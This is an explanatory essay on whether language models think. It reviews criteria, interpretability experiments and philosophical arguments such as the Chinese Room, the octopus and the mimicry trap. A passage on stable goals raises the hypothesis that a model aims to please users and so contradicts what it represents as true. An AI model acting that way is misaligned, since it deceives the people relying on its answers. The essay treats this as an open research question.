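People make the same kind of mistake. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who strongly favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the causes an onlooker would find plausible. Claude's account of addition is also what an onlooker would guess, so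 a plausible explanation is poor evidence of privileged access. Lederman and Mahowald see another likeness to people in the apples case, where the model detects a real disturbance and then makes up what it was.

The comparison still allows some self-reports to be useful. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people could often report the result of their thinking, such as a preference, even when they could not report the process that led to it. Similarly, Claude can often name a concept that is active in its J-space, but it gave the wrong account of how it added two numbers.

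## Whether the criteria are enough for thinking

The shoppers who gave the wrong reasons for choosing their stockings were still thinking, so thinking can't require explaining one's own mind accurately. We can also ask whether the three criteria are necessary for thinking, meaning that nothing thinks without meeting them, and whether they are sufficient, meaning that everything that meets them thinks. Ordinary machines and people make good test cases because most people already agree about which of them think.

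### A route planner, a family tree and an umbrella

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, uses a map to explain theories that base representation on shared structure. A map represents a city because the distances between its symbols mirror the distances between places. Nobody says that a paper map thinks, but it doesn't use its own information, so it is a weak test of whether the criteria are enough for thinking. A car's route planner does use its information. If an engineer changes the position stored in its memory, its directions change accordingly, as the Othello network's moves did when researchers altered its internal representation of the board.

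A family-history database can connect facts. If it stores only who is whose parent, it can still find Ada's maternal grandmother by looking up Ada's mother and then that woman's mother, which answers a two-hop question whose answer nobody entered. Programs can also check work. The proof checker Lean finds errors more reliably than people do. Lean checks proofs that others have written, but a program that factorises a number and then multiplies the factors back together checks its own answer.

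People often think without meeting all the criteria. Someone who sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella has drawn a conclusion about the weather, probably without checking it. Someone who pictures a friend's kitchen is thinking about it without concluding anything. Representation is harder to do without, because thinking about a kitchen seems to require something in the head that stands for it. But interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires whenever these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

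| Criterion | Meets it, but few would say it thinks | Thinks without meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | Route planner | No agreed case |
| Connecting concepts | Family-history database | Someone picturing a kitchen |
| Self-checking | Factorising program | Someone taking an umbrella |
| All three together | Route planner that tests its routes | Both of these people |

The last row matters most for whether the criteria work better in combination. A good route planner represents the roads and joins them into a route that nobody stored. Before announcing the route, it can check it against a list of closures and look for another if it fails. The combined criteria exclude Block's lookup table, but they include the route planner, which few people would say thinks.

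A defender of the criteria could reply that common usage is wrong and that the route planner thinks a little. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions for representation to some degree, and that language models meet them to a higher degree.

Another option is to add a condition about range. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across many environments, especially new ones. A route planner can choose another road when a bridge is closed, but it can't work out why a friend is late. In the J-space experiments, by contrast, swapping France for China changed a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Range separates language models from route planners, but it comes in degrees, and nobody has established how much range thinking requires.

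### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also describes degrees, but of understanding rather than thinking. It starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and distinguishes three tiers by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing through a feature, such as the one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a feature for eyes that responds to the colon in a typed smiley and to computer code that draws an eye. Attention helps build such concepts. For example, it can carry information about "Golden Gate" to the position of the word "Bridge", where the next part of the layer combines the two.

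*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. The part of each layer that processes positions separately does most of this work. It expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, suppresses the weak ones, and compresses the list again using weights learned in training. In a simplified example, a strongly active bridge feature makes the layer add this to the residual stream:

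0.9 × (San Francisco) + 1.0 × (completed in 1937) + 0.8 × (designed by Joseph Strauss)

Each bracket stands for a direction in activation space. At later tokens, the model can retrieve whichever fact is relevant. This tier also includes tracking changes, as the Othello network did when it updated its representation of the board after each move.

A model with *principled understanding* uses a compact rule that connects many facts, instead of storing each fact separately. An example is grokking, in which a model first memorises the answers to sums and only later switches to a general method.

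A model that reaches a high tier keeps its cruder mechanisms, such as storing passages word for word, learning which words commonly follow which, and exploiting shallow correlations. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think researchers should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, rather than which tier the whole model belongs to. Several mechanisms may work at once, as when Claude reached the answer "Austin" both through the intermediate step "Texas" and by a shortcut. They see this reliance on many different mechanisms in parallel as a difference from human thought. A model may also answer one question by applying a principle and a very similar one by recalling a memorised phrase.

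The tiers are more informative than a simple pass or fail, but they don't cover self-checking. The middle tier is also easy to meet on its own, since a database links facts too. But a database doesn't meet the tier below, because it can't recognise Ada's mother in a photograph or under a nickname. The evidence for the top tier comes largely from small networks trained on a single task, so it is less certain how often large models answer from principles.

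### An argument from rationality

Some philosophers think that a machine could have all this and still not be a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from the idea that thinkers are by nature rational:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

Both premises can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think, even though they look contradictory. "Rational" here means responding correctly to evidence in most cases, so that one's starting points support one's conclusions.

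The second premise depends on what a model's evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang think this evidence is only about patterns of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example that the probability of the word "bananas" in a sentence is poor evidence for a conclusion about the fruit. If the model's conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be sound, but it would be thinking only about words.

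Stoljar and Zhang support the first premise by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They find it more reasonable to suppose that this person isn't thinking than that the person is thinking so badly. The premise allows for ordinary human mistakes, since it requires only that thinkers are rational by and large.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the first premise with an argument of their own:

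1. Anyone who is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. An incorrect inference is still an inference.
3. Making inferences is a kind of thinking.
4. Therefore, anyone who is being irrational is thinking.

A bad inference is still an inference, as when a teacher marks a pupil's inference wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues show that this holds on three rival accounts of inference. Paul Boghossian says that people infer when they take their premises to support a conclusion, and they can be wrong about that. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum say that an inference follows a rule built into the mind, and a built-in rule can be a bad one. On Cameron Buckner's less demanding account, an animal infers when it classifies a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones. For example, some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who misjudges the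 depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference.

This reply counts against the premise as worded, but Stoljar and Zhang imagine a more extreme case than a pupil's mistake. If a pupil's answers never had anything to do with the questions, the teacher might well doubt that the pupil was inferring anything.

The second premise is easier to attack because experiments bear on it. Millière and Buckner note that the premise is less convincing if models can represent things outside language. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using information about the state to find the capital. This result is compatible with the model representing only the *word* "California", but a feature that responds to photographs of a bridge is harder to explain that way.

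### Inference and association

Gottlieb and colleagues defend the possibility of machine thought, but argue that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association, not by inference. In association, one thought brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" brings up "France", whereas in inference, one thought leads to another by giving a reason for it.

The proposed test checks what can change the step from one thought to the next. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick whenever they smell it. Learning that the fish was covered in poison doesn't stop the nausea, because the link isn't based on a reason. Two kinds of experience can weaken the link. *Extinction* means repeatedly meeting one thing without the other, as when a dog keeps hearing a bell but gets no food. *Counterconditioning* means pairing something with an experience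 of the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. If only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change a step, it is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to the main ways of changing a model's behaviour:

| Method | Example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia, where the pair is rare | Extinction |
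| Training on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting | A higher "temperature" makes the choice of words more random | Not a direct change to any one step, much like putting electrodes in a brain |
| Conversation | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not association, but not a response to reasons either |

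Conversation is the difficult case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, apparently because it has found the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks more like learning a rule than like association. But they argue that people act for a reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so it can't give the model a new belief to act on.

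The weak point is the claim that new beliefs require new weights. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing beliefs, which a model would store in its weights, from currently active beliefs, which would be in its activations and can change during a conversation. A person with severe amnesia can still follow an argument, even though they may forget it within minutes.

The test also seems to misclassify a network that researchers understand well. Only training, not argument, could change the clock-arithmetic network, so by this test its steps are probably associative. Yet it did sums it had never seen by applying a trigonometric rule. How a system acquires or loses a habit therefore doesn't reliably show how it computes an answer.

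Millière and Buckner look inside the network for the difference between association and logic. An association depends on particular contents, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat", while a rule of logic works the same way whatever the subject. They describe a network trained on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. Given a = 5, b = a and c = b, for example, it would have to find the value of c. The network began with shallow rules of thumb but eventually learned to follow the chain whatever the names and values were. There is also evidence that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, and that stored knowledge can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe. People's beliefs interfere with their logic in a similar way.

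The distinction exposes a gap in the second criterion. "Dallas" might bring up "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" might bring up "Austin", without the model treating anything as a reason. Two-hop questions with invented names in the prompt are a better test, since training cannot have linked names that were not in the training data. Even if association explained every result, Gottlieb and colleagues would still count what the model does as thinking. A person who thinks of lawyers on hearing the word "unscrupulous" is thinking without making an inference.

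### The Chinese Room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published an objection that applies even to a machine that follows rules perfectly. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person compares the shapes of the characters with the rulebook and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle's argument has roughly this form:

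1. The person does what a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols according to their form.
2. The person does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known answer is the systems reply, which *Agents and Philosophy* summarises. According to this reply, the whole system, including the rulebook and the room, understands Chinese even though the person does not. Searle answered that a person who memorised the rules would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

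Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that no single neuron understands language. If ignorance in a part proved ignorance in the whole, people wouldn't understand language either. The person's lack of understanding therefore doesn't prove that the room lacks it, though this doesn't establish that the room understands. Searle's reply, in which the person memorises the rules, assumes that the person would notice any understanding the rules produced. This is questionable because a system can lack access to its own workings, as Claude did when it misdescribed how it adds.

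In Searle's argument, the person doesn't understand Chinese whatever the rulebook contains, whether it amounts to Block's table or to a detailed model of the world. If the argument succeeds, meeting all three criteria is not enough for understanding. But the argument doesn't help distinguish a program that models the world from one that looks up stored replies.

A related argument concerns how words get their meaning:

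1. A system understands words only if it can connect them to things outside language.
2. A model trained only on text never encounters anything outside language.
3. Therefore, it does not understand words.

Some argue that thinking also requires sensory grounding, meaning that words must be connected to perception of the things they describe. Anyone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one unknown symbol to another. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem by imagining a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' small talk. Bender and Koller argue that if one islander invented a catapult and described it, the octopus would have no idea what a catapult is, because it has only encountered the islanders' words.

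Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text does connect a model to the world, since cats cause people to write about cats. The connection can be indirect. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A clever enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the octopus would succeed with the catapult.

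Millière and Buckner describe another reply, based on Saul Kripke's theory of names. In that theory, people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about because they got the name from others who were already using it. A model might likewise inherit the reference of its words from the people who wrote its training text. But Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as others do, and philosophers disagree about whether models can have intentions or need them for their words to refer.

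Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros that contained a single 1, along with a few examples that named the 1's direction. After examples of only north and east, the model could identify south and west. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so that the labels no longer matched ordinary usage. Similarly, after seeing the names of reds matched to numerical colour values, it could match the names of blues to theirs. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and it needed only a few examples to apply those relations to the grids and colour values. These were also text, though, so the experiment didn't connect the words to anything a person could see or touch.

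The second premise doesn't apply to the many models that also train on images. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue, however, that a model's internal states are about the world if training selected them for representing the world accurately. On their view, training on human ratings of factual accuracy could produce such states in a model that only reads text, while a model with a camera could lack them.

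### Representations without settled goals

On most theories, representing the world is not enough for having beliefs, because a belief also affects what the believer is disposed to do, given what they want. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They find strong evidence of representation. Models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selects these states by keeping the weights that improve predictions, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

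The evidence about action is less clear. In one study, language models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An early ChatGPT model made more generous offers if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents give better evidence of planning. They divide a large task into smaller ones, test their work and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and goals.

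However, the user sets an agent's goal, and an agent with no lasting memory loses what it learned when a session ends. Small changes in a prompt can also produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious objection. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today does not share the goals of the one that wrote a poem yesterday. Another is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. The second reply is easier to test, because it predicts that a model will contradict what it represents as true when the user would prefer a different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the question open.

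None of the three criteria tests for stable goals. They don't need to if "thinking" only means using information to reach an answer, since a system can do that without wanting anything. But calling a model a *thinker*, with beliefs of its own, is a further claim that the experiments on representation don't support by themselves.

### Thinking without experience

Others hold that the missing ingredient is consciousness. One version of their argument goes as follows:

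1. Thinking requires states that are about something.
2. Only conscious experience can, in the end, make a state be about something.
3. Language models have no experience.
4. Therefore, language models do not think.

Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. In one survey, however, 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Some researchers think consciousness depends on how living bodies work. Others think language models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a global workspace. The J-space experiments have since made it less clear that the models lack a workspace.

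There are good reasons to doubt the second premise, which ties thinking to consciousness. A name that someone couldn't remember at lunch may come back while they are washing up, which suggests that a search continued without their awareness. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. Gilestro also separates intelligence from experience, noting that people can call a corporation intelligent without supposing that it feels anything.

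A defender of the premise could answer that the search was about a name only because the person can consciously recall names. No experiment on a network's activations could refute this claim, because it concerns what gives activations their meaning. Someone who accepts it should regard the three criteria as tests of something that only resembles thinking. Whether the claim is true makes no difference to predicting which problems a model will solve.

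### When success counts as mimicry

Gilestro thinks many sceptics have made their position impossible to refute. In what he calls the mimicry trap, an observer decides in advance that a certain kind of being can't have some ability, then treats any behaviour that would normally show the ability as imitation.

His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who wrote accomplished poetry in Boston. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, and that the wrong done to enslaved people is not comparable to anything in the debate about AI. He finds the same form of argument in animal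 research. As crows made hooked tools and solved harder problems, critics attributed their success first to instinct, then to conditioning, and then to a narrow adaptation.

Among writers on AI, he concentrates on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose argument he reconstructs like this:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models process only the formal structure of text.
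3. Therefore, language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro objects that Floridi doesn't say what finding would count against the second premise. Without such a finding, any success by a model counts as another example of processing form. Gilestro proposes a "concession test", in which sceptics must name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds. The same result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

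Many experimental sceptics would pass this test. The researchers who rewrote letter puzzles in invented alphabets knew what success would look like, because people solved the puzzles. Gilestro's charge fits arguments from definition much better than this kind of work. He accepts that a specific objection about leaked test questions can be correct and treats such objections as a warning sign only when critics use them to dismiss everything a model does.

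Gilestro also imagines that an existing language model had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no known history. He suspects that many people would rate it as more intelligent than they do now. He may be right, but some of that difference would be reasonable. A teacher who learns that a pupil saw the exam paper beforehand should give the mark less weight, and developers know that a model's training data includes an enormous number of exam papers. Gilestro agrees that a system's history is evidence, and asks how much weight it should keep as evidence from behaviour and from inside the network accumulates.

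Supporters face the opposite charge, that they name an ability before anyone has demonstrated it, as McDermott's programmer did by calling a loop UNDERSTAND. One example is calling a model's written steps a "reasoning trace". Millière and Buckner also note that models that can do advanced mathematics have failed variations of the question "Is a kilogram of metal heavier than a kilogram of feathers?"

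A supporter can explain each such failure as a slip by a model that does have the ability, and sometimes this will be true. But if no failure could count against the ability, the supporter's claim is as hard to refute as Floridi's. Gilestro's concession test applies to supporters too. Before announcing that a model reasons about weight, its developers could commit to withdrawing the claim if its answer is still "they weigh the same" when the question mentions two kilograms of feathers.
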